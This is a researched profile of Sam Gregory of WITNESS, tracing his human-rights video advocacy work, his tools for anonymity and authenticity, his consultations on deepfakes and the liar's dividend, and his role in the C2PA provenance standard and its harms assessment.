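# Sam Gregory: from human-rights video to deepfakes and AI policy

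## What did Sam Gregory do in human-rights video before he worked on AI?

Sam Gregory is a human-rights advocate who worked for about 25 years at WITNESS, a non-profit organisation that helps people use video to document and contest abuses, and who ran it from 2023 until 28 August 2026. Since 2018 much of his work has concerned synthetic media, which means images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, or passes off an invented event as real. Gregory's career matters to debates on AI because he came to the subject with an unusual background. He had spent some eighteen years working with people whose footage was genuine but who struggled to get anyone to believe it, or who were in danger because others believed it.

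### From handing out cameras to planning campaigns

The musician Peter Gabriel conceived WITNESS during his tours for Amnesty International in the 1980s, when survivors told him of abuses that the perpetrators had denied or buried despite written reports. He thought film made such abuses almost impossible to deny. As Farrell and Allan recount in *Redrawing boundaries* (2015), a scholarly history of the organisation, the Reebok Foundation showed little enthusiasm when he first proposed it. Then, in March 1991, George Holliday filmed from his Los Angeles balcony as police officers beat Rodney King, a Black motorist. People around the world saw the tape, and a year later WITNESS opened with Reebok's money and space in the offices of the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights.

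WITNESS's original idea was to give activists cameras, expecting that the footage would be enough. Six months in, it had some 2,700 applications to process and had sent out only a small number of cameras. By 1995 it had equipped more than 60 organisations, but broadcasters such as the BBC and CNN were often unwilling to use the footage. Journalists worried about whether it was timely and authentic. In a 2008 interview that Farrell and Allan quote, Gregory said that news media also liked stories with an individual victim and an individual perpetrator, and had less interest in the structural abuses that many activists were trying to show.

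So by 2002 WITNESS was training its partner groups, helping them edit, and working out with them who should see the videos. Then phones got cameras, and equipment stopped being the obstacle for a growing number of people. In 2007 WITNESS opened the Hub, a website where anyone could upload human-rights footage. It turned the site into an archive once other platforms met the same need. In 2012 Gregory launched the Human Rights Channel on YouTube, which selected videos that other people had shot and put them in context.

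Gregory joined the organisation in 2000 and led its programmes for more than fifteen years. Much of his campaign work was in South-East Asia and Latin America. He has a first-class BA from Oxford and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, which he attended as a Kennedy Memorial Scholar. He says he came into the field as a video-maker and advocate and had to learn the technology as it changed.

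### Video for the people who decide

In those years Gregory taught video advocacy, the use of video made for a chosen audience to change policy, practice or law. The standard text is *Video for Change* (2005), a handbook that grew out of WITNESS's training materials. Gregory was the lead editor and wrote the introduction, working with colleagues including Gillian Caldwell, then WITNESS's executive director. Little of the book is about cameras. Gregory writes that a beginner can learn to film within hours, and that the critical stage is planning. A group that does not know why it is making a video, and for whom, will limit what the video can do. A film that rallies supporters needs a different approach from one that has to persuade a committee of sceptical legislators, and neither necessarily belongs on television.

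WITNESS called this "smart narrowcasting", which meant making a video for the few people who could decide the matter rather than for everyone. It used this approach in Mexico, where Neyra Cervantes was murdered in 2003 and her cousin, Miguel David Meza, confessed under torture to killing her. WITNESS and a Mexican human-rights commission co-produced a film about the two cases, *Dual Injustice*, and in 2006 used it in an international campaign for Meza's release and a new investigation. Meza left jail after three years. Cervantes's mother, Gabriel and the actor Diego Luna also took the matter to President Felipe Calderón, and in March 2009 Mexico's attorney general and interior minister promised to follow both cases personally.

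The outcome is documented, but it is hard to tell how much the film contributed, because a bereaved mother and several celebrities also backed the campaign. Nearly all advocacy of this kind has the same problem. Gregory's official WITNESS biography, *Sam Gregory, Executive Director*, credits him with supporting more than 20 campaigns, with screenings at the UN, the US Congress and the UK Parliament, and with "real policy change", though both the count and the claim of policy change are WITNESS's own. Gregory has been fairly open about the problem. In a 2017 article, he and two co-authors argued for evaluating such videos by tracing how they are supposed to have their effect, rather than by final outputs and audience figures. They also conceded that bystander footage usually has no plan for how it will have an effect.

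Online video made narrowcasting harder. Platforms such as YouTube rewarded sensational videos, and activists who posted there could not choose who watched. In 2008, WITNESS wrote on the website MediaShift that it had generally preferred narrowcasting "until recently". When *Kony 2012*, a film about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, reached an enormous audience, Gregory wrote an analysis in which he disagreed with much of the criticism and asked readers to consider what the filmmakers had intended and what the film had done.

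From 2010 to 2018, nine years by the count in his doctoral thesis, he also taught a graduate course at the Harvard Kennedy School on human-rights advocacy with digital and participatory media. Many of his students were mid-career professionals. Two fellowships influenced his later work. In 2010 he held a residency at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center on the future of video-based advocacy. In 2013 he became a fellow of the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organisation in California, where he learned the methods of structured speculation he has used since. In his thesis, *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (Gregory, 2024), he admits that the methodology of his earlier speculative papers was "more opaque than necessary".

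### Hiding faces and proving facts

From about 2011, WITNESS also built phone software with the Guardian Project, a developer collective that makes privacy tools. The partnership's two best-known products had opposite purposes.

The ObscuraCam app finds and blurs the faces in a picture. It also removes the metadata, which is the record of time, place and device that a phone attaches to what it captures. A protester can then post an image of a march without showing the police who attended. Gregory describes ObscuraCam as the first publicly available tool for visual anonymity in mobile images and video.

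InformaCam, later renamed CameraV, adds encrypted data to a video as the user films, such as the phone's GPS position and nearby wireless signals. An investigator can then compare this data with the video's claimed time and place, and check whether anyone has tampered with the file. ProofMode, a lighter successor, gathers similar data in the background while the owner uses the phone's ordinary camera. It also adds a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if someone changes the picture or its data. Neither tool rules out a staged scene, but both make the time and place much harder to contest, which narrows the dispute to what happened in front of the lens.

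The two apps work against each other, a conflict Gregory discusses in a short article, *Technology and Citizen Witnessing* (2015). He asks the reader to imagine an activist who has just filmed the testimony of someone the police have assaulted. If she uploads the video at once, it may draw attention in time to make a difference, but the police can watch it too, so she should blur the face and remove the metadata. If she keeps it for a prosecution, she must leave both intact, because a court will want to know who is speaking and where and when she filmed. Many activists want to use their footage both ways, but they have to rely on consumer services designed for neither purpose.

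Gregory quotes a Syrian, writing under the name Rafeeq, who described government teams that monitored protest videos online. Rafeeq's friend denied under torture that he had joined any demonstration, and the interrogator then showed him protest footage in which his face was clearly visible. Videos that carried this risk did not reliably get attention either, because more than half a million videos and images of violations had come out of Syria in four years and any one of them could go unnoticed among the rest.

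Gregory argued that platforms should protect privacy by default and let people choose to add metadata when they want others to find and trust their footage. Real-name rules on sites such as Facebook worked against this. The principle is reasonable, but it leaves the choice to the person filming and gives the people being filmed little control. Gregory raised this problem himself, and thought that part of the answer was for more people to learn to judge such risks, backed by better design and law.

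In July 2012 YouTube introduced a tool that lets users blur faces in their videos. WITNESS had been pressing the company to do this and had used ObscuraCam as a "reference design", a working example to show that it could be done. WITNESS lists YouTube's feature among the "tangible results" of its tools. Gregory writes, a little more cautiously, that the research and the case for visual privacy "informed" YouTube's decision. ObscuraCam was available a year earlier, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't show how much it influenced YouTube compared with the company's other reasons.

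### Distant witnesses

Gregory was also preoccupied in these years with the people watching. In an interview for IFTF's profile of him, *Sam Gregory*, he traced this interest to live streams from the Syrian city of Homs and from the Occupy protests. He thought that viewers who could see events as they happened, through the eyes of someone there, might do more than feel sorry. In a 2015 article, *Ubiquitous witnesses*, he used the term "distant witnesses" for viewers far from an event who take an active part in witnessing it, for instance by translating, checking facts or raising the alarm. He hoped for a relation between them and the person filming that he called "co-presence", a word he borrowed from work on virtual environments. "With live video," he told Popular Science in *How Livestreaming Video Could Change The Face Of Justice*, "you have the possibility of trying to generate action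 while things are happening."

Gregory (2016) also warned that immersive media could encourage people to watch and express themselves without helping anyone, and could draw attention to dramatic moments and away from structural causes. He asked why empathy should count for more than solidarity or action.

From 2016 to 2019, WITNESS worked with activists in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, the city's poor and heavily policed neighbourhoods, to test live streams meant to give distant viewers something to do. The project was called Mobil-Eyes Us. An early pilot during the 2016 Olympics included broadcasts from Vila Autódromo, according to WITNESS's *Mobil-Eyes Us Pilot*. The team later built an app that let an activist group send a Facebook live stream to selected supporters whose skills it knew. The group could ask them to translate, explain the background, give legal guidance, or simply be present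 so that more people saw what was going on. Choosing the viewers also kept out the trolls who gathered on the activists' public pages.

In a trial in April 2019, the collective Papo Reto streamed a children's Easter party that a local women's group had organised in Complexo do Alemão, a large cluster of favelas. The distant witnesses included Brazilian expatriates in New York, researchers, a journalist and some WITNESS staff. Belisário and French reported in *Live Easter in Alemão, Rio de Janeiro* that several participants felt connected to the event, and one found it hard to leave. But many did not know how to help. Those without Portuguese depended on volunteer translators who could not keep up. One contributor spent the time worrying about performing well instead of listening. Another had no sign that anybody was reading their comments and felt "like I was writing into nothingness". Participants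 found it easy to send messages of support but hard to do useful research, and one reckoned that a non-expert would spend the first twenty minutes just finding the relevant websites.

Belisário and French concluded that people need a specific request from someone in the community. That had been the original plan, but in this trial the WITNESS team gave the prompts. The participants were also hand-picked sympathisers, and the event was a peaceful party. If these participants struggled, a crowd of strangers would presumably have struggled more during a police raid. The trial provides no evidence that a distant witness changed anything in Alemão.

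The project's other findings are more encouraging about storytelling than about action. WITNESS's *Storytelling in Livestreaming* (2019), which discusses earlier streams from a housing struggle in the Favela da Skol, argued that a series of broadcasts could tell a story that no single stream could. Gregory's *Live-streaming for frontline and distant witnessing* (2021), which drew on more than 100 streams, similarly concluded that selection and a deliberate narrative, with room for ordinary life and joy, helped viewers connect better than relying on spontaneity did. This approach was partly meant to avoid attracting an audience that came only for violence.

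Safety remained a problem, and Gregory's thesis is not altogether consistent about it. In one passage he writes that the Rio activists were careful about what they showed, and so avoided the "self-surveillance" seen in the Occupy movement, where constant streaming had exposed the protesters themselves. In another he writes that the streams did result in self-surveillance, which harmed the activists' own aims, and that they lacked the impact the activists sought. Both may be true of different streams. The general risk is well documented. *The Stepping into Visibility Model* (2021), whose cases include a favela group that used social media as protection against police brutality, examines how the visibility that activists achieve can make them vulnerable. Kissock-Mamede (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, points out that demagogues in Brazil have also used live streams to reach audiences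 in real time with little or no scrutiny.

### A change of mind about metadata

Both the apps and the streams raised the question of what a recording reveals, and Gregory's view of this, like his field's, shifted over the decade. In his early work he gave little weight to video as evidence. The war in Syria changed that, as activists and lawyers began to develop methods for filming to a standard that a court might accept, and these methods depend on metadata.

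In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance, and "metadata" became almost a synonym for spying. In 2015 Gregory accepted that distrust of metadata was justified and added his own examples: poachers located animals from tourists' Instagram photographs, drone strikes relied on patterns in phone data, and stalkers found women through their pictures. He contrasted these uses with "metadata for good", meaning data that the person filming chooses to attach.

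In the thesis, Gregory recounts how attitudes to metadata changed. Snowden's disclosures made people suspicious of it, and WITNESS then tried to put it to a benign use through ProofMode. Later, as governments and companies grew alarmed about misinformation, metadata became respectable again, and developers began to promote apps that record it at the moment of capture to show that a picture is real. This last change was under way when he took up deepfakes in 2018.

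## Why did he turn to deepfakes in 2018, and what did he recommend?

Deepfakes appeared in late 2017 and reached the news early the next year, when members of a Reddit forum used AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. According to *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, journalists even speculated that a fake video could lead a head of state to declare nuclear war. Gregory had a more practical worry, based on the people he already worked with, that convincing fakes would give anyone who disliked an activist's video a better excuse to dismiss it. Critics could already call a video staged or say that it came from another country, and sometimes they were right, since old footage often circulated with a false caption.

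The activists were also poorly equipped to respond. In 2018 an investigator could expose a recycled photograph in thirty seconds with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online, but might need three days to verify a picture from Ghouta in Syria. There was no good equivalent of reverse image search for video. Hobbyists had built most of the verification tools, according to WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), a summary of an expert meeting it held that June.

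In a 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Gregory said groups from Brazil's favelas had told WITNESS they expected others to use deepfakes, or just the idea of them, to challenge any video the groups shot of police or military violence. Their leaders had already faced smears made with Photoshop.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend in a paper they released as a draft in the summer of 2018. Once the public knows that AI can produce a convincing video of something that never happened, a police officer who is filmed beating a prisoner, for example, can say the recording is a deepfake. He doesn't have to explain how anyone faked it, because his audience already knows that somebody could have. The person who filmed him then has to prove that the recording is real.

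Proving that a real video is authentic is usually harder than exposing a fake. An investigator can expose a fake by finding the original or a single inconsistency, but authenticating a real video means accounting for every step from the camera to the screen. Meanwhile the news moves on, and people who don't want to believe the video have a reason not to, even if nobody has made a deepfake.

In a recent case from Minneapolis, a video surfaced days after federal agents killed a man named Alex Pretti there in early 2026. It showed an earlier encounter between him and the Department of Homeland Security. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a research programme on data integrity, recounted for Poynter (2026) that many people on social media insisted AI had made the video, and that journalists had to scramble to answer them. These doubters were commenters, whereas *Deepfake detection with and without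 content warnings* gives the usual definition, which covers people with an interest in discrediting the footage. But an official with such an interest can use the same doubt.

### The meeting of June 2018

WITNESS held its meeting on 11 June 2018 with First Draft, a project on misinformation at the Harvard Kennedy School. The thirty participants were technologists from inside and outside companies, machine-learning specialists, academics who worked on synthetic media, human-rights researchers and journalists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so the published summary does not name who said what. Gregory counts the summary among his own publications. It includes the observation that people should worry less about fakes that pass as real than about losing the ability to show that anything is real, an idea that became central to his later work.

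The researchers disagreed about whether forgers or detectors would win. The summary concluded that detectors would probably win if they had enough examples of each new kind of fake to learn from, so participants suggested that platforms pool the fakes they found. They also wanted forensic researchers to work with journalists and human-rights investigators and test their methods on the same set of videos. They recognised that detectors could do harm too, since even a false-positive rate of 0.001 on a large platform would wrongly flag a thousand of every million genuine videos. Some of the technical advice was short-lived, including watching for distortions around the mouth, missing blinks and no visible pulse. WITNESS already noted early research casting doubt on the pulse test.

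The first of the eight recommendations was that WITNESS support research into provenance, or how to track a file from capture through editing to sharing, without exposing vulnerable people or excluding those who lacked the tools. Participants thought this was much harder than the public enthusiasm for blockchain suggested. A closed system, such as one for crime-scene photographs, could do it, but covering every phone from every manufacturer would be much harder. Another problem was the "analog hole", in which someone points a camera at a screen showing a fake and gets a new picture. The research led to a 2019 report, *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*.

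WITNESS asked the platforms to coordinate their response and to build a reverse search for video, which investigators already wanted for ordinary recycled footage. It urged extreme caution about deleting content, because YouTube had removed videos from Syria that could have served as evidence. Outsiders cannot see what circulates in private groups on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, so one suggestion was a button that would let users check a suspicious clip against a server.

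Satire complicated the recommendations, though none was specifically about it. Platforms already shared tools for finding and removing images of child abuse, and the law required them to act. But a fake video of a president might be a joke or a warning, like the one in which the actor Jordan Peele voiced a fake Barack Obama. A detector can establish that a face is synthetic but not what the video's maker meant by it. WITNESS also expected some people to label deceptive videos as satire to get past fact-checkers. It proposed inviting artists and "provocateurs" to later discussions.

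At the end, the participants quickly ranked possible solutions. They put authentication tools among the easiest gains and action by platforms among the most important. They put communication between the AI industry and the communities that AI affects in the lowest group, though Gregory spent much of the next two years on it. WITNESS acknowledged that most participants were from Silicon Valley and elsewhere in the United States, and recommended bringing in people from the Global South.

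WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* page describes the June meeting as the first multi-disciplinary one on preparing for deepfakes. Gregory's biography at the World Economic Forum credits him with starting the "first globally focused effort" in 2018. Others were already working on the problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding media forensics through its MediFor programme, and academic researchers had released FaceForensics, a large collection of manipulated faces for training detectors. Chesney and Citron's paper covered the legal options, mostly American ones. None of these was a joint effort by engineers and human-rights workers, so WITNESS's claim about the meeting is plausible, though it rests on WITNESS's own account. "Global" is a generous description of the meeting and fits Gregory's work from 2019 onwards much better.

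### Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia

The consultations under Prepare, Don't Panic began in Brazil with a meeting for grassroots activists. Another followed in São Paulo on 25 July 2019, and WITNESS lists favela-based activists and journalists among the participants. WITNESS's workshop report, *Deepfakes* (2019), describes women as overwhelmingly the main targets so far, through sexual images made without their consent.

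On 26 November WITNESS and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights gathered 30 people, most of them from six African countries. *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* (Johnson, 2020) records that grassroots representatives in Pretoria feared their own governments more than the threat usually imagined in American discussions at the time, a foreign power putting false words into the mouth of a senior official. They imagined the police faking a video to justify an operation, or state agents framing activists so that opponents would attack them. They also feared that a fake could set off mob violence in places with ethnic or political tensions.

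They made mostly modest requests, asking for plain documentation of existing detection techniques and their limits, training materials in local languages, and a reverse image search inside WhatsApp. Journalists suggested that newsrooms share forensic specialists because none could afford its own. When WITNESS showed them Twitter's draft policy on synthetic media, most preferred labels to removal except in the worst cases, since fact-checkers cannot easily debunk a video that has been taken down. They also doubted that Twitter understood their societies well enough to label content correctly.

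The Malaysian meeting, on 3 March 2020, had 35 participants from Southeast Asia, India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan. Each received twelve red stickers to place on a wall of possible threats. The category "zero trust", a world in which nobody believes any recording, drew the most stickers. Among individual threats, attacks on women activists and journalists came first, followed by cyberbullying and fake sexual images. Participants also worried that courts short of money and expertise would start to reject video evidence altogether. They asked for access to detection systems, a database of experts whom journalists could call, and short public-education videos in several languages.

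These rankings are useful, but they don't measure regional opinion, because WITNESS chose the participants, supplied the list of threats from its earlier workshops, and held the vote after a morning of presentations. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020), some participants began the day thinking that deepfakes were no worse than existing manipulation, and Gregory argued that participants should be seriously concerned now. The similarities between Pretoria and Malaysia are more persuasive where they concern practical needs that participants knew from their own work, such as the lack of forensic help. WITNESS has continued the consultations. Its *Fortifying the Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media* (2024) describes a two-day workshop for more than 25 Brazilians in São Paulo in May 2024.

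### When the remedy does the damage

Gregory drew on these meetings for an article in the academic journal *Journalism* in March 2022. In his thesis, he summarises the article as describing three ways deepfakes can harm activists and local journalists: through the fakes themselves, the rhetoric about them and the proposed solutions. The third point was the least familiar, and mostly concerns who can use the new systems and who has to use them.

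At the Malaysian workshop, fact-checkers complained that only academics and companies had detection tools, so a national broadcaster with the right contacts might get an answer about a disputed video while a village reporter got none. But publishing the tools for everyone would let forgers study them and learn to beat them. The fact-checkers wanted a "Goldilocks" arrangement, with different levels of access for different users. In its programme, WITNESS also calls for investment in detection to match investment in the tools that create synthetic media.

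Gregory was also worried about "forced inclusion", in which a system pulls people in against their interests. Designers who think about fairness usually worry about the more obvious danger of leaving people out, for instance those whose phones are too old to run an app. Tools such as ProofMode let activists choose between safety and proof, but they lose much of that choice once newsrooms expect provenance data with every video and treat its absence as a warning sign.

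As more cameras and platforms record provenance, footage without it looks more suspicious, which pushes more people to adopt the system and strengthens the expectation that footage will carry provenance. Participants had already used the term "ratchet effect" for this in June 2018. Going back becomes difficult even if the system turns out to do harm, and a less scrupulous government could find new uses for the tracking. People who cannot safely say who they are lose the most.

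Rose's article for Poynter suggests how this might happen. He wants provenance to become normal so that audiences will be sceptical of media without it. He also wants people to be able to opt out of sharing too much data, but an opt-out gives little protection if audiences distrust those who use it. The ratchet effect is still a prediction, and Rose notes that few devices or platforms have fully integrated any provenance standard. Doing nothing also has a downside, because provenance is one of the few ways to prove that a real video is real. Gregory responded by trying to influence the design of these systems rather than opposing them.

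### Was the threat exaggerated?

From 2018 to 2020, the sceptics had a good case. Deeptrace, a detection company, estimated in 2019 that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornography targeting women. When Facebook banned deepfakes in January 2020, a VICE headline called political ones "a Problem That Doesn't Exist", and WIRED called the ban "a Solution to a Distant Problem". In the same European Science-Media Hub interview series as Gregory, Denis Teyssou, who worked on verification tools, saw "too much hype and confusion". He pointed out that the best-known supposed deepfake of the period, a video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed drunk, was real footage slowed down with ordinary editing software.

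Gregory accepted most of this. WITNESS told the Pretoria workshop that deepfakes were not yet widespread or a problem in politics, and that mislabelled and crudely edited videos were far more common. The first of its twelve recommendations on deepfakes was to tone down the rhetoric. In the 2019 interview, Gregory argued that talk of the "end of truth" helped people who were already telling the public to believe nothing, and that accepting the excuse "it's a deepfake" too early might cause the collapse of trust that everyone feared. He thought preparing meant using the time before good fakes became common.

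His position is somewhat awkward because even a calm campaign about deepfakes spreads the idea that video can deceive people, which by Gregory's own reasoning does some harm. He also predicted in Malaysia that the tools would become easier to use, move to phones and be used on a large scale, which was a reason for concern as well as for calm.

The prediction was right, and by early 2026 Rose was describing a torrent of photorealistic fakes. The White House had shared a picture of a protester under arrest in Minneapolis, altered to add tears and darken her skin, and millions saw it on X even though several news outlets debunked it. When President Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists were unsure whether it was genuine, and the New York Times found that AI detection tools were of little help. Equal access to detectors, which Gregory had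 wanted for years, would therefore not have settled the question. According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), Gregory presented cases from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force at a summit in July 2025, including real material that looked fake.

The sceptics still have a point about effects. A 2025 review of the research, *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, describes abundant speculation about what deepfakes could do to society. It also cites experiments in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos, but people can fail to spot a fake without changing their vote or opinion because of it. Gregory treated the question as open in 2025, when his talk at the re:publica conference was listed in the programme with the question of whether fears about AI were justified or just scaremongering.

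The Minneapolis and Maduro cases support his expectation that doubt about genuine footage would become a serious problem, but they don't show that panic caused that doubt. By 2026 people had seen plenty of convincing fakes themselves, and they might have become just as suspicious if nobody had written about the end of truth.

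## What part did he play in technical standards and company advisory groups?

Gregory did most of his standards and advisory work through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group made up mainly of technology and media companies that publishes an open technical standard of the same name. C2PA brings together two projects from 2019. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter, and the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times founded Project Origin. WITNESS belonged to the coalition from its start in 2021.

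### How a signed record works

Suppose a newspaper photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the time and the type of device. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data that would be different if anyone altered the picture. It combines the assertions and the hash into a claim, which it signs with a secret cryptographic key. If an editor later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes and signs a new claim that refers back to the camera's. Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues proposed this design in *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, the Adobe-led project's August 2020 white paper, and C2PA built on it.

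A viewer's software can then recalculate the hash, check the signatures and look up the signers on a list of approved signers. C2PA (2025) compares this with the certificates that browsers use to check websites, and it introduced its official trust list in January 2024. The signer is usually the company behind the camera or the program, so a record can be valid without naming the photographer. The photographer can also remove an assertion, such as the location, before publishing, and the record will then show that someone removed a location but not what it was.

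A valid record shows that a listed signer vouched for these statements and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the street was flooded, or that the caption gives the right city. Someone can photograph a fake on a screen, or delete a record and attach a new one that names them as the originator. The white paper acknowledged both problems and warned that valid data does not establish whether the content is trustworthy.

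It was more optimistic about social media. In its example, a platform compresses and crops a news photograph but keeps the record and adds these changes to it. In practice, Tech Policy Press reports, many platforms strip out the metadata and signatures. The viewer then can't tell whether the file ever had a record. A hidden watermark, or a fingerprint calculated from the image, can help software find the lost record in an online store. But this may bring back an earlier version, including a location the photographer had removed, a risk that C2PA (2024) acknowledges in its list of mitigations.

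### Fourteen dilemmas

Gregory had begun to worry about such systems before C2PA existed. He wrote WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) with Gabi Ivens, a Mozilla fellow. The ticks in the title are checkmarks. The report draws on 21 interviews with developers, academics and practitioners, and its subject is what Gregory calls "authenticity infrastructure", the tools and standards that record, carry and display provenance. Most of the products they examined were apps that sign a picture as the user takes it, as ProofMode does. Several developers hoped to build their systems into phones and social platforms, and one advertised "a truth layer for video".

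The report sets out fourteen dilemmas, several of which concern the safety of the person filming. People face pressure to give up privacy to prove their footage is real, and an activist may be in danger if the police find a verification app on her phone. Tella, an app designed for activists, hides and encrypts what its users record, but it had also let them use the phone's ordinary camera, which stored the additional metadata unencrypted.

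People without suitable devices were another concern. The apps might not work on an old phone, or where GPS and internet access were unreliable. They also couldn't confirm that a phone was reliable if its owner had removed the manufacturer's restrictions, because such a phone might report a false location. Ivens and Gregory pointed out that a company called Amber worked mainly with American law enforcement to authenticate body-camera footage, so an officer could have certified video of a protest when the protester had none.

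Platforms would probably introduce their own checks and could then decide what counted as verified as well as what stayed online. In his thesis, Gregory adds that this might tie users to the platform that verified their material and complicate appeals against its decisions. A verification tick could also mislead viewers by seeming to endorse a real video that had a false description.

The developers told Ivens and Gregory that they didn't want people to distrust footage without a tick, but the two warned in their report that this could happen anyway. They wanted provenance to be one signal of trust among several, and people to be free to opt out without prejudice.

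It also explained why this couldn't wait. In 1980 David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology, described the dilemma now named after him: people can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, but by then it is hard to change. Ivens and Gregory thought authenticity tools were close to that point. They were also afraid of acting too soon on deepfakes, and amended WITNESS's slogan to "Prepare, don't panic, but don't over prepare, either." To reconcile these somewhat conflicting concerns, they tried to influence the systems that companies were already building while opposing any rush to make them compulsory.

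### Privacy, from the report to the standard

Gregory claims in his thesis that *Ticks* "heavily influenced" both the white paper and C2PA's specifications. He writes that WITNESS shared the report with senior people at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and that its findings featured at the Content Authenticity Initiative's launch conference. Readers can check part of this claim by following one concern, privacy for people at risk, through the later documents.

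The white paper matches his description. It makes identity optional, lets users remove assertions, and suggests that they preview a record before signing it. One of its three worked examples follows a human-rights activist who records abuse on a smartphone, offline if necessary, and shares the footage without revealing who she is. The example includes ProofMode as a tool she might use.

But Gregory was also one of the white paper's eleven authors, according to Parsons in *CAI Achieves Milestone*, which lists his WITNESS colleague Corin Faife among the contributors. That is good reason to think the report's concerns reached the white paper through him, but it also means the white paper isn't an outside endorsement of the report. Privacy had other supporters too. The white paper's example for creative professionals lets them withhold their editing history because it might reveal trade techniques.

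WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) assessed the design against the questions in *Ticks* and was mostly favorable, but it identified two gaps. The white paper had not settled who would govern the trust list, which mattered to non-commercial and open-source developers who might not get onto it. It also did not provide for independent audits to check that tools weren't helping governments suppress speech or companies harvest data.

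C2PA's guiding principles repeat the white paper's requirement for a review for unintended harm, threats to human rights and "disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups globally". They are more detailed on privacy than the white paper, which asked only for respect for users' common concerns. A specification must not require anyone's identity, and creators must be able to remove sensitive data permanently instead of just hiding it from viewers. However, one clause allows some information to be marked as impossible to remove. Tools must obtain informed consent before they record anything. It must also be possible to implement the standard on cheaper and older phones.

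WITNESS then led an assessment of possible harms. C2PA says in its account of the method that the ratings drew on WITNESS's work and consultations, and it cites *Ticks*. This is the most direct link, but it is not independent, because WITNESS led the assessment. The C2PA (2024) version rates loss of anonymity as high in both severity and likelihood. Its example is an activist who is targeted after accidentally leaving a location in a file. One mitigation is a rule in the specification itself, which since version 2.0 has barred explicit personal information from a class of statements called "controlled assertions".

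Gregory's account of what the documents contain and who took part therefore holds up, but it is harder to know what difference he made. Adobe's engineers might have made identity optional without him, since many of their customers would have wanted that. His influence seems very likely in the activist's example and the clause on vulnerable groups, because these are more distinctive.

### The Threats and Harms Taskforce

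C2PA's Threats and Harms Taskforce, which Gregory says he co-chaired, produced the assessment. His thesis doesn't give the dates of his term. WITNESS (2022) already described itself as co-chair in January 2022. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) says the organisation still held the role and had pushed for the taskforce's creation.

The taskforce looks for security weaknesses and examines how the standard could hurt people, including when it works as intended. WITNESS leads the work on harms. The taskforce adapted one method from Microsoft and another from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, and rated each harm for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and its effect on vulnerable groups. WITNESS also held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. By 2025 the taskforce's list had 38 potential harms, from the exclusion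 of minority languages to police searches for everyone who had filmed in a particular area.

The ratings are the judgement of the people consulted, and nobody measured the harms. They are still striking because a mostly corporate coalition published them about its own product. C2PA gives the highest rating on all five measures to the dangers that genuine footage without a record will come to look false, that people will trust technical signals too much, and that a two-tier system will emerge in which audiences trust large news organisations and doubt small ones.

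The remedies are weaker than the analysis of the problems. In June 2024, C2PA noted that the specifications don't rule out older phones and that guidance on a minimal version was still "to be developed", more than four years after *Ticks* had raised the problem. The other mitigations are advice to the companies that build the tools, or lobbying that C2PA should do in future.

### Other advisory roles

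Gregory also co-chaired an expert group at the Partnership on AI, an organisation in which companies, academics and non-profits work together on the responsible use of AI. The group covered AI's influence on society and the media. WITNESS held the co-chair role by December 2019. In June that year, it had hosted a meeting with the Partnership and the BBC on protecting public debate from AI-generated misinformation. It also took part in the Partnership's steering committee on media integrity.

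Much less is known about his other positions. His thesis mentions a seat on the Technology Advisory Board of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It also mentions advisory groups at Twitter, Facebook and TikTok that dealt with online safety, particular political events and new technologies. The thesis gives no dates for these roles and no decision that his advice changed, so they show only that a court and several companies wanted his advice.

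### Working from the inside

A critic who joins an industry body may give it respectability and get little in return. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* names the members of C2PA's steering committee when the draft appeared in 2021: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic and Twitter. None was a human-rights organisation, but Gregory appeared on the panel that presented the draft to the initiative's members, according to the initiative's *Exploring the Open Standard for Content Provenance*.

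The harms assessment was also useful to the companies. In a September 2021 mailing-list thread, *C2PA Specifications* (Gropper, 2021), participants discussed how the technology might hurt individuals. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe replied by pointing to the draft's section on harms, misuse and abuse and inviting suggestions. His answer was reasonable, but it shows how companies can use a list of unsolved problems as evidence that someone is addressing them.

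Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory concede much of this. They write that C2PA's guidance documents are not binding and that companies can use them "to suggest that human rights concerns have already been addressed". In 2025, they thought it was too early to know whether the recommended protections would survive commercial pressure. They also warn that few standards bodies are as open to newcomers as C2PA was, and that WITNESS had money and expertise that most civil-society groups lack.

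Their case for joining again draws on Collingridge. WITNESS joined while C2PA was writing its rules, so it could help put human rights into the guiding principles. When someone later proposed a feature that might endanger people, WITNESS could appeal to principles the companies had already accepted instead of reopening the argument about values. This is a plausible account of how a small organisation gets a hearing among large ones. However, in their section on governance they don't name any feature that the principles stopped, and an example would have made the case much stronger.

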